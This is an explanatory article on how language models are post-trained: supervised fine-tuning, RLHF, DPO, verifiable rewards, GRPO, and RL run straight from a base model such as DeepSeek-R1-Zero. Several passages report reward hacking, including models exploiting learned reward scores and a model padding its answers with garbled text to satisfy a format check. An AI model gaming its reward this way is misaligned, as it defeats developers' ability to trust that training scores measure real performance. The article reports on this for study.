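# How frontier language models combine RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the base model

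## What are the training stages, and what does "without supervised fine-tuning" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the sequence and repeating the process. Laboratories build such a model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. In post-training, laboratories train it further to answer questions, work through mathematics problems or operate software.

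Post-training relies mainly on three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does the same for answers that pass a check run by a program. For several years SFT almost always came first. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Laboratories have used the label "pure RL" for this approach and for some rather different ones.

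### The base model and mid-training

A base model is a network that has finished pretraining and has learned only to predict text, so it continues whatever document it is given. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then moves on to a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models have learned the fact, but only the post-trained one treats the prompt as a question.

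Many laboratories now blur the boundary between pretraining and post-training by adding a phase called mid-training, a term developers use loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses a working definition of mid-training as a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which developers add more specialised data to the general mixture, often code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also includes extending how much text the model can take in at once. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute, lists pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension as three stages in making the base model, so by its convention the network is still a base model when mid-training ends.

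A base model may already have been trained on text that closely resembles fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues pretrained small models (up to one billion parameters) on 128 billion tokens of web text, varied what they mixed in, and then fine-tuned every version identically. In the one-billion-parameter model, mixing in mathematics problems with step-by-step explanations lowered the prediction loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.942 to 0.851. A code mixture lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888. A general collection of instructions made almost no difference. These models are tiny by current standards, and prediction loss doesn't measure how many problems a model can solve. Still, the result suggests that mid-training can achieve some of what post-training does, so a laboratory can truthfully report "no SFT" for a model that has already been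 trained on many worked solutions.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Take a prompt from Lambert's lecture: "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old." In SFT somebody supplies a good answer, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to exactly that answer. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the example answer and p for the model's probabilities. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

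L = − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

which is the negative log-probability of the whole example response. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The biggest corrections therefore come where the example departs from what the model would have written.

Pretraining uses the same formula as SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two stages both weight every token equally and differ in their data, since SFT uses chosen pairs of prompt and response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a known weakness of SFT to its similarity to behaviour cloning in robotics. The model is trained only to continue someone else's text, but in use it continues its own, so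 an early mistake can lead to text unlike any of the examples, where further mistakes become more likely.

The word "supervised" describes how the model learns and is a poor guide to how much people contributed. The examples can come from a contractor, a stronger model, or the model itself, if a laboratory samples many answers and keeps the ones that pass a check (a procedure called rejection sampling). In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert judges that openly documented recipes now use little human demonstration data.

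### RLHF in three steps

RLHF relies on the fact that it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and far easier than to write a formula for what makes an answer good. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the standard for a few years, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. Laboratories have since replaced most of its parts, but its vocabulary is still in use.

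**Demonstrations.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers to prompts, and used roughly 13,000 training prompts in this step. For the moon landing prompt, a contractor would write a few sentences suitable for a small child, and training on the SFT loss would make GPT-3 more likely to produce them.

**A reward model.** The fine-tuned model then answers the same prompt several times, and a contractor ranks the results. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine answers at once, since ranking nine yields 36 pairs for the price of one reading. Lambert's lecture supplies a plausible pair. Answer A talks of the Apollo program and of astronauts who "collect samples"; answer B begins "People built a special rocket to go to the moon". The contractor prefers B. A reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score r instead of next-token probabilities, learns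 to reproduce such choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(B preferred to A) = exp r(x, B) / [ exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B) ] = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.3. The difference of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% chance that a contractor picks B. Training minimises −log P for the contractor's choice. If the contractor picks B, this is 0.26, but it would be 1.46 if the two scores were swapped. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores. This step used about 33,000 prompts.

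**Reinforcement learning.** Now the contractors step back. The model receives the moon prompt again and writes a fresh answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The central part of the objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the model's own answers y, and p₀ is a frozen reference copy, here the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart: it is the average, over the model's own answers, of log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x). Suppose the new answer scores 2.0 but has become about 150 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the answer counts for 1.5.

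The penalty matters because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. A model trained hard enough to maximize such a score finds poor answers that score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had already justified a KL penalty as a way to keep the model within the range where the reward model is valid. According to the paper, the penalty also keeps the output varied and, in the writing-style tasks, coherent and on topic.

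Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT alone beat a carefully prompted GPT-3, and adding reinforcement learning did better still. Scores fell on some public benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning step.

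### Two changes to the recipe: DPO and AI feedback

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, keeps the comparisons and drops the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as r(x, y) = β log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Inside the Bradley–Terry formula that extra term cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is a loss for the pair in which the contractor chose B:

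L = − log σ( β log [ p(B | x) / p₀(B | x) ] − β log [ p(A | x) / p₀(A | x) ] )

Training on this raises B relative to A, without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training. It also takes less compute than PPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the Allen Institute's post-training recipe, reports that a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one. DPO's average scores were slightly better, though the team had not tuned PPO much. A model trained with SFT and DPO has learned from preferences without reinforcement learning in the strict sense, though people often call this process RLHF.

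Training with AI feedback keeps the RLHF procedure but has a model, instead of people, make some of the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote around ten principles in plain language and had a model apply them. The model first criticised and revised its own answers to harmful requests, and the revised answers became SFT data for a pretrained model. Then a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model. Labels for helpfulness still came from people.

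### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks can be scored without predicting a contractor's judgment, such as math problems with known answers and code that can be tested. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) for training on such signals. It keeps the KL penalty from the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function v(x, y), which returns a fixed amount (10 in *Tulu 3*) if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

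The Allen Institute's prompt set had just under 30,000 items. About half were mathematics problems with reference answers, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a short program can check. The training was a short stage at the end of a conventional pipeline, starting from models that had already gone through SFT and DPO. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5. When the team added a reward model's score to the check, results got noisier. Much larger uses of the same idea came a few months later.

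The moon-landing prompt shows a limit of the method. A program could check that the answer has exactly three sentences, but not that a six-year-old would understand them.

So a laboratory has three kinds of signal to choose from, and each requires somebody to have something ready beforehand:

| Signal | What must exist first | Whose text the model learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example to copy | A complete good answer | Whoever wrote the example | The model inherits the example's limits |
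| A preference to satisfy | Comparisons between answers | Its own, in RLHF; a stored set of pairs, in DPO | The score only approximates the judgement |
| A result to verify | An answer key, tests or a rule | Its own | The reward covers only what the program checks |

These methods are mathematically more similar than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues write them all as one kind of update, which shifts the network's weights to make some text more or less likely, by an amount that a coefficient sets. In SFT, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the text comes from the model being trained and the coefficient depends on the reward. Fine-tuning on rejection-sampled answers falls between the two, because it uses text that a model sampled earlier and a coefficient of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. It is usually called SFT, although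 a checker determined which answers were correct.

### What "pure RL" can mean

At least three claims travel under this phrase, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

In the strictest sense, "without supervised fine-tuning" means that no SFT of any kind took place between pretraining and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero meets this definition. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. *Olmo 3* includes a branch of the same type, named RL-Zero.

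A weaker claim is that there was *no SFT on reasoning traces*, meaning long worked examples of a model thinking before it answers. *Magistral* (2025), from Mistral, presents the reasoning model Magistral Medium as the product of "pure RL" and heads the relevant section "reasoning RL from scratch". Mistral left out the priming with reasoning traces that laboratories call a cold start. But training started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which, as its name indicates, had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment differs from DeepSeek's.

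Having no reasoning SFT is easy to confuse with having no SFT at all, because *Magistral* compares its model with DeepSeek-R1-Zero and marks both as having had no reasoning SFT before RL. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Mistral Medium 3 solved 26.8% of problems before RL, and Magistral Medium solved 73.6% after it. For DeepSeek, the same comparison lists DeepSeek-V3 at 39.2%, but that is the instruction-tuned model, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained from it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero started at 15.6%, so treating 39.2% as its starting score underestimates how much it changed during training.

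The third claim, that the model learned with *no human labels*, is broader than DeepSeek's own claim that the method removes the need for "human-labeled reasoning trajectories". The reward still compares each final answer with a known correct one, and somebody had to produce the problems, answers and test cases. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* also states that the large share of mathematics and code in the base model's training text had exposed it to a significant volume of reasoning. According to the appendix, that text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This doesn't contradict the claim about skipping SFT, but it would be an overstatement to say that the model "learned to reason without human examples".

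In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmfulness but, unlike DeepSeek, made SFT a central stage of their method.

### Where the reward comes from and where training starts

People sometimes present RLHF and "training without SFT" as rivals, as though a laboratory had to pick one. They answer different questions. RLHF specifies where the reward comes from. Skipping SFT specifies where reinforcement learning begins. All four combinations exist:

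| | Reward from a model of preferences | Reward from a check |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts from a base model** | GPT-2 summarisers (2019) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero; the RL-Zero branch of Olmo 3 |
| **Starts after SFT** | InstructGPT; Constitutional AI | Tülu 3; Magistral Medium |

The top-left corner, reinforcement learning from human labels without SFT, is the oldest. More than five years before DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Ziegler and colleagues used reinforcement learning on human choices to train a pretrained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with no supervised stage in between. (For their writing-style tasks, they fine-tuned on books first.) Summarisation took 60,000 human judgements. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because contractors used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Bai and colleagues also started their ordinary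 RLHF models, which they compared with their constitutional ones, directly from pretrained networks.

Human preferences can also influence a run in which they don't set the reward. PPO needs a second network that estimates how much reward to expect, and in the Tülu 3 runs with checkable rewards, the team initialised that network from a reward model trained on preferences.

All of these combinations are possible, but some are harder than others. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. Bai and colleagues therefore used their supervised phase mainly to bring the model's answers roughly in line with the desired ones, so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration. Without that phase, a base model has to produce answers worth rewarding on its own, and how often it does so depends heavily on its pretraining and mid-training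 data.

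## How does reinforcement learning from a base model work?

In the basic procedure, developers give a base model a problem with a known answer, have it write several solutions, check them, and change the network so that the solutions that passed become more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed that this can work at large scale with no fine-tuning beforehand, and most later attempts copy or correct its design.

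### The setup of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active for each token) that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team placed each problem in a short template that makes a solution the natural continuation. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks before answering. It names the tags that should surround the reasoning and the answer, gives the problem, and ends where the assistant's reply would begin. It contains no advice about how to reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team kept the template this bare to observe how the model developed by itself.

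The reward has two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer matches the reference answer or, for programming problems, whether the code passes test cases. The format reward depends on whether the reasoning is inside the required tags. Neither part measures the quality of the reasoning, so a muddled derivation with the right answer gets the same reward as an elegant one.

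This limits training to problems whose answers a program can check. An appendix lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 competition programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which DeepSeek gives as 1.6 passes through the data. That would imply about 208,000 problems, but the appendix lists fewer than half that many reasoning problems. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 processors for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and excluding the cost of pretraining the base model.

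### GRPO: scoring answers against each other

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the model based on rewards. Its researchers had designed GRPO as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO uses a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the language model and has to estimate the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek argues that this is nearly impossible for long chains of thought, because the language model may later retract what it has written. GRPO drops the value model and instead compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question.

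Suppose the model writes G answers to a question and they receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the rewards )

If only the first of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, ignoring the format reward. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the other three. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the correct answer contains both a decisive insight and a pointless digression, both become more likely.

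The full objective is

maximise the average over i of min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The two versions differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and made 16 updates from them, so by the last update the network had already moved. The clip function limits how far one batch can push the model. With ε at 0.2, for example, a good answer brings no further gain once it has become 20% more likely than when the model wrote it.

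RLHF also uses a KL term, but here it constrains the model much less. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model p₀ with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Because the reference model moves, the penalty mostly limits how fast the trained model drifts, whereas InstructGPT's penalty held the model near a fixed starting point. DeepSeek also put the penalty directly in the objective. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, which can implicitly penalize long answers.

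### When every answer fails

If all four answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group about solving the problem, even though the group took as much computing time to generate as any other. The same happens when all four are right.

The base model therefore needs at least one success in a group. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶:

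| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one correct answer in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 15.6% | 93% |

The last row uses DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 at the start of training, 15.6%. Because this is an average, the model's success rate must have been much lower on some problems and much higher on others. The model can start learning from the easier ones. As it improves on them, its success rate on related harder problems may rise too, and groups that used to contain only failures start to contain a success.

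*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this precondition on six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. Each model had eight attempts at each of 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. All six produced enough correct answers to provide a training signal for reinforcement learning.

An all-fail group can still teach the model something if the reward includes anything besides accuracy, as *EFRame* (2025) explains. When accuracy is the same throughout the group, the other part of the reward determines the advantages. Suppose one of four wrong answers has its tags in order under DeepSeek's two-part reward. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, and the well-formatted wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the correct answer in the earlier example. This helps a base model learn the format early on, even from problems it can't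 solve. But if the other part of the reward favours short answers, the same arithmetic reinforces wrong answers for being short.

### What the model learned, and what it didn't

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. Taking the most common answer among the 64 raised the score to 86.7%. The January 2025 version of the paper gave a lower single-attempt score, so older comparisons may understate the model's performance. The model also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and outperformed about 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

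Test problems may have leaked into the pretraining text. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with the benchmarks, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. The model scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which is a cleaner test because it came after the base model's knowledge cutoff.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The team's choices also contributed to this growth, although DeepSeek attributes it entirely to the model's own adaptation. When the team raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

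The best-known observation from the run is the "aha moment". Partway through solving an equation, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to re-examine its steps. DeepSeek found that ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "retry" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. The length limit doubled at around the same point, so the extra room may explain part of the rise.

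Phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" in a model's answers don't prove that it has gained a new ability. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and found these phrases in its answers before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but the answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

The model was also unpleasant to use. It sometimes switched between Chinese and English within one chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and after the reasoning it gave only a bare final answer. None of this cost it any reward. The narrow training also left it weak at writing and open-domain questions. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base, was far ahead on everyday requests:

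| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 39.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 86.1 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 85.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 70.0 |

DeepSeek addressed these defects in DeepSeek-R1, which brought supervised fine-tuning back.

DeepSeek decided against a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit the scores from such reward models in long runs. A reward model could in principle have scored readability and helpfulness too, but a comparison with a known answer is much harder to exploit. An appendix describes a case from the work on DeepSeek-R1 in which the score from a helpfulness reward model rose during training while performance on Codeforces fell. Retraining the reward model to close each loophole would have taken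 more computing time and complicated the pipeline.

### Replications on open models

Within about two months, several groups had repeated the experiment on smaller models and published their code. Their results show which parts of DeepSeek's training method matter.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed almost everything optional from the training method. Starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, the researchers used plain PPO instead of GRPO, with no KL penalty and no format reward. An answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They collected about 129,000 problems, used a language model to estimate the pass rate for each, and discarded those with a zero or very high rate. This removes many of the groups of answers that would have been all wrong or all right. After 1,100 steps, they selected about 13,000 problems that the 32-billion-parameter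 model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 steps.

DeepSeek had run its own recipe on the same 32-billion-parameter base, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's recipe on Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

The differences are small enough to call this a tie. Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but each of DeepSeek's steps used 512 answers, while each of theirs used 8,192 (128 problems with 64 attempts each). By that count, their model generated more answers in total.

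The tie shows that GRPO isn't essential. DeepSeek had tested both methods on a 16-billion-parameter model and found PPO considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ, a parameter that controls how much PPO relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. With λ at 1.0, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO. Hu and colleagues also settled on 1.0 and found training less stable at 0.95.

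Their model also improved on tasks outside its training problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 74.4%, against 55.1% for the base model and 69.2% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Results depended heavily on model size, however. After the same training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% on AIME 2024 and a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.0%.

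Qwen2.5 is an unusually favourable starting point, since its base models already follow instructions and check their own work to some degree. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, therefore applied one recipe to ten base models from several families. They used GRPO with a reward for correctness alone and about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with the difficulty adjusted to the model. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose for every model:

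| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9 | 61.9 |

The method also works on models other than Qwen, but a model's final performance depends heavily on how well it performed before training. Llama 3.1 8B roughly doubled its average score and still finished far below where Qwen2.5 7B started.

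The study also shows the all-fail problem in practice. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the harder MATH problems, its answers rarely earned a reward. They got longer but no more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5 7B did best when trained on the same hard problems, while training on easy ones made its answers shorter and less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B's training also collapsed under a strict format rule, which gave −1 to any answer without the required box around its result and so penalized many correct solutions.

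Longer answers were an unreliable sign of better reasoning. Mistral 7B's answers grew longer partly because they filled with incoherent text in mixed languages. Most Qwen2.5 models wrote more without reflecting noticeably more often. In Mistral Small 24B, however, the share of answers showing behaviours such as verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50%.

### Two biases in GRPO

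Liu and colleagues found that the arithmetic of GRPO also contributes to longer answers. The common form of the algorithm works token by token and divides each answer's contribution by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and is 100 tokens long, each token receives a push of −0.0058. At 1,000 tokens, each receives only −0.00058. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, and the model drifts towards them. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones, but a model that fails often will still tend to write long answers when it is wrong.

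The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers in a group agree. In a group of 16 answers, a correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one and 1.00 if it is one of eight. Without the division, these figures would be 0.94 and 0.50. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that are almost too hard or almost too easy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes such questions as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rare answer in the group. Added up over all 16 answers, the evenly split question still has about twice as much influence as the question with one correct answer. Without the division, it would have more than four times as much.

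The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group mean, and the token sum is divided by a constant instead of the answer's length. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not drop. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this method for 27 hours on eight A100 processors and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024.

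Liu and colleagues' work also raises doubts about how large the gains from this kind of training are. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks when it received only the question, but 7.9% when the question was placed in DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning on a suitable set of problems brought it to about 40% either way. That is a gain of about 32 points with the template and 7 without it, and much of the larger gain came from recovering performance that the template had disrupted. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers. If so, a Qwen "base model" already resembles a fine-tuned one, and experiments on it are weaker evidence about skipping SFT than they appear to be.

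### Scaling to a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, which appears to be the largest published run of this kind in 2026. The team, from Ant Group and several Chinese universities, began with a base model of one trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. Like DeepSeek, it sampled 16 answers per problem and rewarded accuracy and format. It limited answers to about 4,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit every 800 steps, up to 64,000.

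After 3,600 steps, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 and 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 test. A smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters, reached 71.7% on AIME 2024 after 5,200 steps of the same training. The larger model learned faster and finished higher, although some of its lead presumably comes from a better start.

Only this first stage is strictly reinforcement learning from the base model. The team next collected the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model trim redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the trimmed solutions. Further reinforcement learning followed, and these later stages raised the AIME 2026 score to 92.5%, still below most of the leading models in the team's comparison, which scored between 89.8% and 98.3%. The model learned from its own text throughout, but the finished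 version has been through supervised fine-tuning, despite the "Zero" in its name. For harder problems later in training, the team also stopped checking answers with a rule and used a language model to compare them with the reference answers.

In tests on the smaller model, Tang and colleagues compared ways of reducing the number of all-fail groups. Ordinary clipping makes this harder because a token with a probability of 1% reaches the 20% limit once it rises to 1.2%, after which it has no further effect on the update. For a base model, the first steps of a useful line of reasoning may be such unlikely tokens. The GRPO variants DAPO and CISPO strengthen the signal from these tokens, and both reduced the share of all-fail groups much faster than GRPO. They were also less stable, and CISPO, which learned fastest, was the most likely to collapse.

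Part of the instability came from the software. The team used one program to generate answers and another to compute updates, and rounding made the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. With the standard calculation, training collapsed within about 800 steps. Training remained stable when the team calculated the ratio ρ directly from the two programs' probabilities.

Studies disagree on whether the KL penalty is needed. Hu and colleagues got their best results without it, and Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based reward makes it unnecessary because a rule stays valid however far the model moves. But when Tang and colleagues left it out of the first stage, the reward eventually crashed. The results probably differ because Hu's team updated the model exactly once on each fresh batch of answers, while Tang's updated it several times, letting small errors build up.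 If so, the penalty guards against numerical drift, which was not its purpose in RLHF.

Models can exploit gaps in even simple reward rules. An early version of Ring's format reward only required the model to mark off its reasoning, and the model learned to append endless garbled text after the answer. Requiring the answer to end properly stopped this. Answers also grew longer for less obvious reasons, even on easy problems that the model already solved at the first attempt. The first-stage objective summed the signal from every token without correcting for length, which the team chose to get a base model to reason at length at all. Once long reasoning was established, the team switched to averaging the signal over each answer. This restores the division by length that Dr. GRPO removes, but it kept answer length flat in the team's tests.

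## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

When a model's test scores rise after reinforcement learning, it may have learned new methods, or it may more often use methods it had already learned in pretraining. Both would raise accuracy on the first attempt, so researchers also let the base model try each problem many times to see whether it eventually finds the same solutions.

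### Counting problems solved in k attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success rate q per attempt, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

On a test with two problems, a base model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it might solve A in 90% of attempts and never solve B.

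| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a single answer. The base model does better with 14 or more attempts, because it still has a small chance of solving B.

Researchers don't know q, so they generate n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If one of four answers is correct, the estimate for pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

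### The argument that the base model could already do it

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared trained models with their starting points by giving both many attempts at each problem. The mathematics tests used models that others had trained directly from base models, including those of Zeng and colleagues on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models led at the first attempt, but with more attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although those runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

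The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself and tested it on competition problems held out from training:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training produces most of the gain early and most of the loss late. On the easier MATH500, pass@256 was a point above the base model's after 150 steps, then fell below it.

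The Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's reach. The probability test is weaker support than the counts because it covered only two problems.

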